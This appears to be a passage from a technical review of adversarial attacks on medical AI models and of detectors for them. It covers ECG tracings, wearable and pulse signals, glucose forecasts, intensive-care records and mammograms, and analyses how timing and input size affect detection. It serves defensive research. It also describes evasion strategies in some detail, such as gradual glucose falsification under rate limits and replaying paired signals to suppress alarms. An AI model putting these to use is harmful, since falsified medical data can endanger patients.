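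Two medical specialists compared altered tracings with the originals. On average, they judged that the two tracings belonged to the same diagnostic class in 246.5 of 250 pairs. In another test, they had to say which tracing in each pair was altered. They were right for 95% of the pairs made with PGD but only 62% of those made with the smooth attack (59% for one specialist and 65% for the other). Guessing would give 50%. Both attacks limit the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one sample, yet the specialists spotted PGD's changes much more often, so the norm is a poor guide to what a reader notices. In practice, a doctor would not have the original for comparison.

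*ECGadv* (2019) supports both findings. People who compared altered tracings thought a measure of smoothness was a better match than the L2 norm for what they could see. Cardiologists labelled a shuffled set of 48 tracings, 12 originals and three altered versions of each, and gave every altered version the same diagnosis as its original. This test was stricter than showing the tracings in pairs, but it was small.

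Random noise does not reliably undo the smooth attack. Han and colleagues added noise to altered tracings, smoothed the result and still obtained adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), they thought the attack would be hard to carry out on data from a real device such as a smartphone.

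### Models that resist altered tracings

Much recent work tries to make the ECG model itself more robust instead of adding a detector. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang and colleagues (2025) used adversarial examples to train a model that screens children for weak heart function. Their training method takes the model's uncertainty into account and works with any network architecture.

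*CPR* (2025) reports that a model trained with its method reached an F1 score of 0.632 under a smooth attack on PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, compared with 0.541 for median smoothing. Even the higher score leaves many wrong diagnoses. Median smoothing replaces each sample with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated spikes but has little effect on slow changes, so it works better against the older kind of attack. *CPR* also matches the guaranteed robustness of randomized smoothing but runs the model only once per tracing, whereas randomized smoothing has to classify many noisy copies.

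An attacker can also alter the medical content of a tracing instead of adding fine noise. *SCAR* (2025) generates such alterations, which it calls semantic forgeries, and proposes using them to train both models and clinicians. A test for jagged edges would be of little use against a forgery with the smooth shape of a real abnormality.

### Spliced tracings

People who wear a heart monitor might try to hide a heart condition from an employer or insurer by substituting someone else's heartbeat for their own. *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie, 2025) describes detectors for this fraud. The researchers recorded 54 people during seven activities, including sitting, climbing stairs and running, and cut the recordings into four-second segments. They replaced parts of one person's segment with parts of another person's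 from the same activity, and blended each join over a few samples.

Their best models, which combined a convolutional network with a transformer, were more than 99.5% accurate on heavily fragmented forgeries and averaged 98% when the donor supplied the last half or quarter of the segment. Forgeries with more pieces may be easier to detect because they have more joins. Ten separate fragments can create 20 joins, while replacing the second half creates one. A segment copied whole from another person has no joins, so the researchers used a separate network to check whose heartbeat it was.

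The models learned from simulated versions of the forgeries they were meant to detect, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of forgery. Continuous monitoring also needs a very low false-alarm rate. With a 30% overlap between segments, a new segment starts every 2.8 seconds, or about 30,900 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% would therefore mean about 309 false alarms per wearer per day.

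### Checking the heartbeat against the pulse

A second sensor can help check a heart tracing. Each heartbeat sends a pulse wave to the finger, where an optical sensor records it a fraction of a second later. If someone falsifies only the tracing or only the pulse recording, the two may stop matching.

*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* tests this idea on 627 intensive-care recordings that contain both signals. The researchers altered ten-second windows by adding spikes, slow drifts or constant shifts, freezing the signal, or replaying an earlier recording. They compared six general-purpose detectors with a purpose-built check that compares heart rate with pulse rate and tests whether a pulse arrives 80 to 600 milliseconds after each beat.

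When the attacker altered only the pulse signal, the six detectors had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 to 0.90, where chance was 0.54. The physiological check reached only 0.66. It measures mainly the timing of beats, and a constant shift or a brief spike may leave that unchanged. The best of the seven was Isolation Forest, an outlier detector that received ten summary features for each signal and two that describe how the signals relate. With thresholds chosen for the best F1 score, three of the detectors flagged the following shares of unattacked windows:

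| Detector | Normal windows | Sensor faults and false monitor alarms | Real medical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 25% | 47% | 30% |
| TranAD (a transformer) | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| LSTM autoencoder | 17% | 19% | 21% |

More than half of the test windows were attacked, which favours low thresholds, so a hospital would choose higher ones. But all three detectors flagged real medical events more often than normal windows, so patients having such events would set off more false alarms. A classifier trained on attacked windows detected attacks with an F1 score of 0.97, but its F1 score for recognising real events was at most 0.02.

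The physiological check fails when the attacker controls both signals and replays the same earlier segment in each. Every value is then a real measurement and every pulse follows its heartbeat, but the recording is from the wrong time. Against this attack, and against one that speeds up or slows down both signals together, the detectors had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.55 in comparisons of each altered window with its own original, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

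Some monitors reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when two sensors show the same problem. This rule can help an attacker, because falsifying one signal may be enough to suppress an alarm. In the benchmark's simulation of such a monitor, replaying the pulse signal alone suppressed 38% of the heart-rate alarms on recordings of real emergencies, and replaying both signals suppressed 48%.

*ConformalShift* (2026) describes an attack on an ECG monitor that adjusts its thresholds as doctors confirm or reject earlier diagnoses. The attacker leaves the signals unaltered but changes the order of events, which shifts the thresholds and therefore the monitor's later decisions. Because every tracing is genuine, a detector that inspects each one separately cannot find the attack.

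### False glucose readings and missed attacks

Glucose models forecast a patient's blood sugar so that an app can recommend insulin. A falsely high reading can lead to an overdose. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) simulated an attacker who intercepts the Bluetooth link between the sensor and the phone. The researchers used eight weeks of readings from six people with type 1 diabetes and attacked an LSTM that forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. They knew of no real attack on such a system.

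The attacker could change only the sensor readings, to values between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. In fasting patients, the attack turned between 67.4% and 100% of normal cases into predictions of high glucose, depending on the patient. After a meal, the range was 44.2% to 97.9%. The attack also succeeded after a meal in 28% to 100% of cases where the patient's glucose was actually low, which is when extra insulin would be most dangerous.

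These perturbations are large. A jump from 90 to 180 mg/dL in five minutes is a rise of 18 mg/dL per minute, while glucose monitors typically show their steepest warning arrow above 3 mg/dL per minute. A simple limit on the rate of change would catch that jump. An attacker who knew the limit could make each five-minute reading 15 mg/dL higher than the last and reach 180 in half an hour.

Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, tested three learned detectors instead, on 12 patients. One compares a reading with its nearest neighbours. Another, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around normal data. The third, MAD-GAN, is a generative network that learns what normal sequences of 12 readings look like. The researchers trained each detector either on all 12 patients or only on the three whom the attack fooled least often. The changes in the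 table are relative to training on everyone, and the last column is a limit calculated from the first, because no detector can catch more than 100% of attacks:

| Detector | Change in detection rate | Change in precision | Highest possible detection rate when trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | +27.5% | −5% | 78% |
| One-class SVM | +16.8% | +7.5% | 86% |
| MAD-GAN | None | About the same | 100% (reported) |

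When trained on all patients, the nearest-neighbour detector missed at least 22% of the attacks and the one-class SVM missed at least 14%. The misses were not spread evenly across patients. One patient often had high glucose without any attack, so false high readings were hard to tell from real ones, but they stood out in a patient whose glucose was usually normal. Training only on patients whose attacks are easier to detect narrows the range of readings the detector treats as normal, so it catches more attacks but can also flag more genuine high readings.

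MAD-GAN's perfect detection rate may be partly due to using an hour of readings at a time, but the model differs from the other detectors in too many ways to be sure. With its settings, the one-class SVM could raise false alarms on about half of a patient's 288 daily readings, or about 144 a day.

### Comparing regular signals with hospital records

*ROAST*, a later study from the same group, extends the experiment to two sets of hospital data. Again, the gains come from training on less vulnerable patients, this time with some simulated attacks added. The table shows the largest gain on each dataset:

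| Dataset | Sampling | Falsified value | Largest relative gain in detection | Highest possible detection rate before the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Every five minutes | Glucose, up to 499 mg/dL | 27.8% (nearest neighbours) | 78% |
| MIMIC-IV | Irregular | Pacemaker rate, 150–200 per minute | 89.8% (one-class SVM) | 53% |
| Sepsis records | Hourly | Heart rate, 120–140 per minute | 3.13% (one-class SVM) | 97% |

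Regular sampling and few variables did not guarantee better detection. The nearest-neighbour detector caught more than 99% of attacks on the sepsis records with every training set, but at most 78% of attacks on the glucose readings when trained on everyone's normal data. Because the attacks differ in size and the detectors' thresholds are very low, these figures can't be used to rank the datasets by how hard it is to detect attacks on them. In the white-box tests, the one-class SVM's precision was only 0.54, compared with 0.9996 for MAD-GAN. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

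The most surprising result is on MIMIC-IV, where the one-class SVM missed at least 47% of attacks. The highest pacemaker rate in the original data was 130, so a rule that flagged anything above 130 would have caught every attack with no false alarms. When the possible attacks are this crude, a limit on one variable can work better than a detector that uses all variables together.

Regular sampling is most useful for finding changes that happen too fast. A limit on the rate of change makes sense when each reading is a real measurement taken five minutes after the last. In hospital data arranged by the hour, imputation may repeat the same creatinine value for 12 hours until a new result arrives, and the sudden jump would break the limit even though nobody had tampered with the record.

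When data have only one or a few channels, a false value is less likely to get lost among hundreds of normal ones, but there is also less to compare it with. Known physiology helps detect an attack only if the false signal violates it, which a replayed recording does not. For glucose, a finger-prick test could provide the missing comparison. The attacker in the 2024 experiment could read the finger-prick results but not change them, so a result of 85 mg/dL while the sensor reported 190 would reveal either an attack or a faulty sensor.

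## What temporal dependence does to detection

In principle, temporal dependence should make a false value in a patient record easier to find. A heart rate of 115 is ordinary in intensive care, but it looks wrong between readings of 85 and 86. Dependence helps the attacker mainly when false values change as slowly as real ones, or when gaps in the record leave no nearby reading for comparison. Even so, researchers often cite time as one reason patient records are difficult to work with. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* lists the temporal structure of records among the reasons nobody had studied such attacks before 2019, and Watson and Al Moubayed give a similar reason for the lack of detectors.

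### A false value in a single hour

Take a standardised, normally distributed measurement with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours, as in the earlier example of a backdoor trigger. A simple model with these properties is

$$x_t=0.9\,x_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad \mathrm{SD}(e_t)=\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx 0.44 .$$

The best prediction for each hour is 0.9 times the previous value, and $e_t$ is the prediction error.

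Now an attacker raises the value in one hour by 1. A detector that ignores time compares the false value with the whole spread of normal values, so the change amounts to 1 standard deviation. A detector that predicts each value from the previous hour has a typical error of only 0.44, so the same change amounts to about 2.3 standard deviations. If the detector also uses the following hour, its typical error falls to

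$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.9^2}{1+0.9^2}}\approx 0.32,$$

and the change amounts to about 3.1 standard deviations. The following hour helps because the record has to drop back to its true level.

The table shows how often each detector would catch the change. In the third column, the detector checks only the altered hour, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the last column, it checks all 48 hours, so it needs a higher threshold to avoid flagging more than 5% of untouched records.

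| Values the detector uses | Size of the change in standard deviations | Detection rate, one hour checked | Detection rate, 48 hours checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered hour alone | 1.0 | 17% | 1% |
| The previous hour as well | 2.3 | 63% | 16% |
| The hours before and after | 3.1 | 87% | 42% |

A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for heart rate. *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care* examined 26,167 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and found a correlation of at least 0.8 between heart rates up to three hours apart. The simple model would give 0.73 at three hours, so real heart rates may be even more strongly correlated over time.

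A change of 1 standard deviation is also close to the largest changes in the typical attack by Sun and colleagues. Their limit of 0.15 corresponds to roughly 16 beats per minute. With a standard deviation of 18 beats, that is 0.9 standard deviations for a detector that ignores time and 2.7 for one that uses both neighbouring hours. The attack's average change, about 2 beats, is only 0.3 standard deviations even for the second detector. Using neighbouring hours therefore helps a detector find the largest edits but not the many small ones.

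No later value exists for the last hour before a prediction, so the detector is limited to the second row of the table. Attacks on mortality models also tend to concentrate in that hour. A hospital could wait an hour for the next measurement before relying on a suspicious prediction, but the delay might harm a patient who really is deteriorating.

### Slow changes

An attacker can avoid sudden jumps by changing more hours. Suppose the attacker raises all 48 values by 1. The first value is still 1 standard deviation too high, but from then on the detector predicts each value from one that is also too high. The prediction rises by 0.9 and the value by 1, which leaves a discrepancy of 0.1, or 0.23 standard deviations. Over the whole record, the discrepancies add up to

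$$\sqrt{1^2+47\times 0.23^2}\approx 1.9 .$$

If the hours were independent, the total would be $\sqrt{48}$, or 6.9. The table compares this attack with three others that also reach a change of 1:

| Change | Total if hours are independent | Total with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour in the middle of the record | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| The last hour only | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| A rise of 0.1 an hour over the last ten hours | 2.0 | 1.1 |
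| All 48 hours | 6.9 | 1.9 |

Temporal dependence makes isolated changes easier to detect and slow ones harder. The gradual rise is particularly effective because it reaches the full change at the last hour, where the model is often most sensitive, yet a detector that accounts for time sees it barely more easily than a detector that ignores time sees a single false value. The backdoor trigger of Joe, Mehra and colleagues is harder to detect for the same reason, since it matches each variable's covariance over time.

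Slow changes require more edits, however. The gradual rise alters ten entries and has an L1 norm of 5.5, compared with one entry and a norm of 1 for the isolated change. Penalising the L1 norm, as the 2018 attack does, therefore favours the kind of edit that a time-aware detector finds most easily.

Despite the total of 6.9, it would be a mistake for a detector to treat the hours as independent, because untouched records would also look suspicious. If the hours were independent, the average of 48 values would have a standard deviation of 0.14. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.56, since a patient whose heart rate starts high tends to stay high. A test that assumes independence and is designed to flag 5% of untouched records would flag about 62%. *Statistical process control of mortality series* (Moran and Solomon, 2013) describes the same problem in control charts, which hospitals use to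 watch for unusual death rates. The charts assume independent observations, and false alarms are more frequent when successive observations are dependent.

### A detector for speech that relies on time

The clearest experimental support for using temporal dependence to detect attacks comes from speech recognition. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) transcribed the first part of a recording alone, then the whole recording. The two transcriptions of the first part nearly match for normal speech, but they differ for an attacked recording because the perturbation works only as a whole.

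This comparison reached an AUC of 0.930 on one collection of speech and 0.936 on another. It also withstood attacks designed with full knowledge of the method, but Yang and colleagues created both the method and the attacks, so this result isn't conclusive. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), from a different research group, describes the method as highly effective against traditional attacks because those attacks damage temporal dependence.

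Yang and colleagues also tried to repair attacked speech with an autoencoder, in the style of MagNet. On one dataset, the autoencoder raised the transcription error on clean recordings almost tenfold and reduced the error on attacked ones by only 3%. In that experiment, checking for consistency over time was much more useful than rebuilding the input.

The speech method does not transfer directly to a mortality model. An LSTM that runs forward through a patient's stay computes its state at hour 24 from the first 24 hours alone, so cutting off the later hours would leave that state unchanged whether or not someone had altered the record. A detector could instead flag a large jump in predicted risk between hours 40 and 48, but a patient who suddenly gets worse would produce the same jump.

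No equivalent test exists for patient records, since Wang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of RADAR's recurrent design. Researchers could run a direct test by training the same detector twice, once on records with the hours in their original order and once with the hours shuffled the same way for every patient.

### Attacks that take time into account

Attacks on other kinds of time series are often visible. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) write in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* that both people and detectors tend to find anomalies more easily in time series than in other data. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) likens changing one point in a series to changing an entire line of an image. But *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial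 Vulnerability* (2022) shows examples in which the original and attacked curves look identical.

Sokerin and colleagues first trained a detector on strong attacks. Whenever its accuracy was above 90%, they reduced the attack's strength by a fifth and trained the detector again. This took three or four rounds for some models and datasets and seven or eight for others, so the final attacks had between about half and a sixth of their original strength. They then designed an attack that increases

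$$L_{target}-\alpha\log D(x),$$

where $L_{target}$ is the classifier's error, $D(x)$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that the series is attacked, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the attack gives to hiding. Across six public datasets, none of them hospital records, this attack offered a better trade-off between fooling the classifier and avoiding detection than the alternatives. Making perturbations consistent over time is still an active research problem, according to *GENADA* (2026), a paper on a newer time-series attack.

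*Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes TSAttack, which uses the temporal structure of patient records to generate adversarial examples from MIMIC-III. From these examples, Zhang and colleagues identify "susceptible temporal patterns" in a patient's record, which they propose using to guide monitoring, whereas Sun and colleagues had ranked single measurements at single hours. The abstract reports better attack performance but gives no success rates or perturbation sizes, and no one appears to have published a replication or refutation.

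The size of the improvement matters because MedAttacker, the attack by Ye and colleagues, also uses the order of visits but gained little from it. Using time to choose where to attack also does not necessarily make the result look natural, since an attack might correctly identify the most influential hour and then put a conspicuous jump there.

### An attack on successive mammograms

Zhou, Hao and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit the comparison between two points in time in *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* (2024). Their experiment used mammograms from 590 patients, 293 with cancer and 297 without. Each patient had a current mammogram and a normal one from about a year earlier. The target model received both images and the difference between their features.

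The researchers built their attack on a simpler model that received only the current image, and they altered only that image. An iterative gradient attack produced several altered versions. They chose the version closest to the earlier, normal mammogram for a patient with cancer, and the one furthest from it for a healthy patient. They did this because cancer changes the breast. The average distance between the two mammograms was 0.52 for patients with cancer and 0.38 for the others.

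The table gives the target model's AUC for diagnosing cancer:

| Attack | Standard model | Model trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.685 |
| Iterative attack | 0.322 | 0.573 |
| Iterative attack, version chosen by distance | 0.205 | 0.548 |

Choosing by distance lowered the standard model's AUC by a further 0.117. When the researchers built the attack on a different type of network, the further drop was only 0.032 (from 0.450 to 0.418), well within the variation between test groups. The benefit of using the earlier image therefore depends on how closely the attacker's model resembles the target.

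Zhou and colleagues say the attack does not use the earlier mammogram, but their selection rule requires it, along with the correct diagnosis. They did not test a detector. A detector that flagged too much change between mammograms would be of little use for patients with cancer, because the attack makes their two images more alike. For healthy patients, the attack makes the images differ more, but so does a real tumour.

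### Why hospital records give less help

The worked example assumes a real measurement every hour. When measurements are further apart, the last one says less about the present. The following figures use the same model and show how large a change of 1 appears to a detector that has only the most recent earlier measurement:

| Hours since the last measurement | Size of the change in standard deviations |
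|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.0 |

After 12 hours, almost all the benefit has gone. The loss would be smaller for measurements that change more slowly than this.

Irregular timing also makes normal values harder to predict. Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, forecast five vital signs one hour ahead in 8,000 MIMIC-III admissions. Their LSTM's error was 56% higher without the step that puts measurements on an hourly grid. A detector based on forecasts would have to tolerate larger errors, which would let an attacker make larger changes without being detected.

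The timing of a test depends on the patient's condition. Staff routinely collect blood in the early morning, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, but may test a patient with worrying symptoms at any time. The hour of a test can predict death better than its result. A detector that treated unusual test times as suspicious would flag many of the sickest patients. These patients also have more data to check. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that surgical patients with severe disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones. If each result had a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, 50 results would cause at least one in 5% of patients, and 250 would do so in 22%.

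Imputing missing values by repeating the last measurement can mislead a detector, because a genuine new result then looks like a sudden jump. The repetition also raises the apparent correlation between neighbouring hours, from 0.9 to 0.94 with one measurement every 12 hours. At that rate, each new result typically differs from the prediction by about 3.4 of the detector's standard deviations, so an ordinary blood test would look more suspicious than the false value in the worked example.

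Interpolation, which draws a straight line between measurements, has the opposite effect. Islam and colleagues use it for gaps of two to six hours. If a false reading lies four hours from the real readings on either side, interpolation turns the jump into a gradual rise and fall, which reduces the total discrepancy from 3.1 standard deviations to 1.6.

Real measurements can also change abruptly when a patient suddenly deteriorates or responds to treatment, as *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* notes. In the MIMIC-III data that Islam and colleagues used, 5% of hourly changes exceeded 18 beats per minute in heart rate or 22 mmHg in systolic blood pressure. At that rate, an average patient would have two such heart-rate changes in 48 hours. With a standard deviation of 18 beats, the simple model would predict only about one. Forecasting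 errors were also 27% above average in the most severely ill patients, so a single threshold would cause more false alarms among them.

Some abrupt changes are ordinary errors. The paediatric study compared hospital records with data from bedside monitors and found good agreement for five of eight vital signs, but also rare large differences. A detector could flag such an error without being able to determine whether it was deliberate.

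Intensive-care staff have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Fried, Gather and Imhoff (2001), in *Online pattern recognition in intensive care medicine*, say that a change over time is usually more informative than one abnormal value, and that alarms with fixed thresholds are often false. *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems* attributes many of these alarms to measurement faults and brief fluctuations. Yet alarms that use time can also go off too often. Imhoff, Bauer and Gather (1998), in *Statistical pattern detection in univariate time series*, found that autoregressive models, which include the equation in the worked example, reliably detected patterns in intensive-care data but were too sensitive for most bedside problems.

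Finally, patients stay for different lengths of time. In the MIMIC-IV data described above, the average intensive-care stay was 6.3 days, with a standard deviation of 6.3 days. Under the simple model, a constant shift of 1 adds up to 1.3 standard deviations over 12 hours, 1.9 over 48 hours and 3.0 over 6.3 days. Longer records therefore give a detector more evidence of a sustained change, but they contain more hours in which a false alarm can occur. Padding short records to a fixed length, as Sun and colleagues did, can also create what looks like a sudden change between the last placeholder and the first real value.

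## What the number of features does to detection

Patient records can have far fewer input values than images, although high dimensionality is the other common explanation for why attacks on record models are hard to detect. Wang and colleagues describe sequential records as "extremely sparse, discrete and high-dimensional compared to image data", and Watson and Al Moubayed list high dimensionality alongside temporal dependence. But the intensive-care inputs in the RADAR experiments had only 19 variables for each of 48 hours, or 912 values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size for X-ray models, has about 165 times as many.

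| Input | Values | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care grid, 19 variables over 48 hours | 912 | All filled, many by imputation |
| 54 visits, codes in 615 groups (RETAIN) | 33,210 | About 164 ones |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | All filled |
| 54 visits, all ICD-9 diagnosis codes | About 756,000 | Almost all zeros |

X-rays are grey, so the three colour channels normally repeat the same picture, but even one channel has 55 times as many values as the intensive-care grid. Coded records can be larger than images if researchers leave the codes ungrouped. ICD-9 has roughly 14,000 diagnosis codes, so the record of a patient with 11 visits would have more values than all three channels of the X-ray.

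Watson and Al Moubayed's best detectors did better on X-rays than on records, so detection accuracy didn't track the number of features in their results either, though the attacks also differed. They also say that RETAIN predicted less accurately on the 62-feature dataset than on MIMIC-III mainly because the 62-feature dataset had fewer features. In their account, extra features make the model more accurate but also make attacks harder to detect.

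### Sparse and dense changes

A simple calculation shows what extra dimensions do to a detector based on reconstruction error. Suppose that an autoencoder rebuilds $d$ values, and that its errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. Across untouched records, the total squared error averages $ds^2$ and has a standard deviation of $s^2\sqrt{2d}$. If an attacker changes $k$ entries by $a$ each and the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the changes, the average rises by $ka^2$. Relative to the ordinary spread, the rise is

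$$\frac{ka^2}{s^2\sqrt{2d}}.$$

The typical attack by Sun and colleagues changes 27 entries. If each change is as large as a normal error ($a=s$), the rise is 0.63 spreads for 912 values and 0.05 for 150,528. If the attacker instead changes every entry by $0.1s$, the rise is 0.21 spreads for 912 values and 2.7 for 150,528.

The table gives the approximate detection rates that these figures imply at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also includes a detector that uses only the largest single error.

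| Change | Total error, 912 values | Total error, 150,528 values | Largest error, 912 values | Largest error, 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 entries by $s$ | 16% | 5.5% | 8% | 5% |
| One entry by $5s$ | 15% | 5.5% | 84% | 49% |
| Every entry by $0.1s$ | 8% | 86% | 5% | 6% |

When a detector sums errors over all features, adding features makes a sparse perturbation harder to detect and a dense one easier. Each extra feature that the attacker leaves unchanged adds noise to the sum but no evidence of the attack. If the attacker changes every feature, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of features, $d$, while the noise grows only with $\sqrt d$.

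The choice of detector matters as much as the number of dimensions. The largest of many normal errors grows very slowly with their number, so the threshold for a single error rises only from $4.0s$ to $5.1s$ when the input is 165 times as large. A detector with that threshold can still find one big edit in a large input. Neither detector does well against 27 moderate changes, even in an input of 912 values, because each change is no larger than an ordinary error.

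Real errors are correlated. If imputation has repeated a creatinine result for 12 hours, an autoencoder that gets one of those values wrong will probably make much the same error in all 12. If errors were identical within groups of 12, the total would vary 3.5 times as much, and the rise from 27 altered entries would fall from 0.63 to 0.18 spreads. Errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated too. If they were identical within groups of 100 values, the dense change to the image would produce a rise of 0.27 spreads instead of 2.7. A detector can reduce this loss by modelling the correlations, as the Mahalanobis distance does, but it has to estimate them from data.

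### Distances, empty entries, units and sample size

"High dimensionality" also refers to several separate problems. One is distance concentration, which means that points with many independent features all tend to be about equally far apart. Suppose one patient is compared with 1,000 others, and all have independent, standardised, normally distributed values. With 912 values each, the most distant of the 1,000 is only about 14% further away than the nearest. With 150,528 values, the difference is about 1%. The nearest records are then hardly more similar to the patient's than the rest, which is a problem for detectors that compare a record with similar ones.

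Actual measurements are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions can be much smaller than the number of features. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) notes that the intrinsic dimension of images, similarly, may be far below the number of pixels. If 20 independent quantities determined all 912 values in a patient's grid, the most distant patient would be more than twice as far away as the nearest. Kernel density also avoids much of the problem because it works in the model's last hidden layer. In the mortality model by Sun and colleagues, that layer has 32 units regardless of how many values the record contains.

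Distance concentration gives little reason to avoid ordinary distances when measuring reconstruction error, a concern that Wang and colleagues raise but don't test. Reconstruction error compares a record with its own rebuilt version, so it doesn't matter whether other patients are all equally far away. Concentration can help detection, because it makes the total error of untouched records more predictable. In the calculation above, that total varies by about 4.7% of its average with 912 values but by only 0.4% with 150,528, which is why the dense change to the image stands out.

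Adding features to sparse data may not make false codes easier to detect. In the earlier RETAIN example, ordinary differences in the number of recorded codes could hide five false ones. If codes occurred independently, the five would raise that number by 0.39 of a standard deviation. Replacing the 615 groups with 14,000 individual codes would add more than 700,000 empty positions to the record, but the number of recorded codes, and therefore the 0.39, would stay about the same. Real patients vary more than independence implies, so the evidence would be weaker in practice. Substituting one code for another wouldn't change the total at all.

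Mixed units can distort a detector's results even with only two features. By the earlier estimate of intensive care ranges, 15% of the range is about 37 mg/dL for glucose and 0.37 mg/dL for creatinine. Without rescaling, the glucose change adds 1,369 to the squared distance and the creatinine change 0.14, so creatinine would have almost no effect on the result. Sun and colleagues rescaled their variables for this reason, but they also note that the tolerable change may differ between measurements. Even after rescaling, a shift of 15% of the range may be routine for one measurement and alarming for another.

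The last problem is too few patients for the number of features. Sun and colleagues had 37,559 records, or 41 for each of the 912 values, but only 4,153 deaths, or fewer than five per value. A covariance matrix for 912 values contains 416,328 distinct numbers. If a detector estimated this matrix from the deaths alone, the squared Mahalanobis distance for new, unaltered records of patients who died would average about 28% more than with the true matrix, assuming normally distributed data. Since the ordinary spread is only 4.7%, a threshold taken from the theoretical distribution would flag nearly all of these records. Setting the threshold on separate clean records avoids this, but the covariance estimate remains noisy. Estimating the matrix from all 37,559 records would reduce the excess to about 2.5%.

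Image researchers also face a shortage of data. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) needed at least 27,648 images per class to estimate how classes of 96-by-96-pixel images were distributed. Two of their three datasets had 300 and 500 images per class, so they generated at least 30,000 altered copies for each class.

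### Does a larger input make a model easier to fool?

Detection also depends on how large a change the attacker needs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that larger inputs make neural networks more vulnerable. Consider a single output connected to $d$ inputs. Before training, its weights typically have a size of about $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the output from growing with the number of inputs. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction changes the output by about

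$$d\times\varepsilon\times\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

Random noise of the same size would change the model's output by only about $\varepsilon$, because most of the effects of changing individual inputs cancel. By this estimate, a model with 150,528 inputs is about 13 times as sensitive to a dense attack as one with 912.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of untrained networks. They find the same growth for all the usual norms, but only because they let the permitted size of the attack increase with the input. If the size stays fixed, their formula implies that the damage grows with $\sqrt d$ under an L-infinity limit, stays the same under an L2 limit and shrinks with $1/\sqrt d$ under an L1 limit. The attack on the intensive-care model penalises the L1 norm, so this theory gives no reason to think that extra features make such an attack easier.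 The proof also covers only feedforward networks, not the LSTM used in that experiment.

Experiments on trained networks tested the theory by enlarging small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but vulnerability increased with size, roughly as predicted. Strong adversarial training eventually removed the effect, but with some loss of accuracy.

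A second line of theory concerns the data instead of the network. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider inputs with every value between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, where 1 means that its members are spread evenly over all possible inputs. For any classifier that assigns the class at most half of the space, the probability that a random member is either misclassified already or can be misclassified by changing at most $k$ values is at least

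$$1-2U e^{-k^2/d}.$$

With 912 values, 27 changes and evenly spread data, the bound guarantees only 10%. If $U$ exceeds about 1.1, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Patient records are far from evenly spread, since most combinations of vital signs and laboratory results never occur. The bound therefore can't explain why the 2018 attack succeeded on more than half of the survivors.

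Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the number of features isn't the main cause of vulnerability to attack. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this doesn't alter the best achievable robustness, as measured by the change per pixel. An ordinary classifier became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weak training. Colour photographs with 3,072 values were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136, and they attribute this difference to the greater variety of the photographs.

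The enlarged digits resemble an imputed record. If imputation fills 12 hours with one creatinine result, the grid has 11 extra values but no extra information about the patient. Those copies may make a poorly trained model easier to fool, but a detector that has a record of which values are copies can check whether they still match.

Later work casts further doubt on explanations based on geometry alone. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration on real datasets and concluded that it isn't the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of possible inputs occupied by image classes shrinks rapidly as resolution rises. For their images, the corresponding bound for dense attacks is below zero. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) shows that more features can even make some linear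 models less sensitive.

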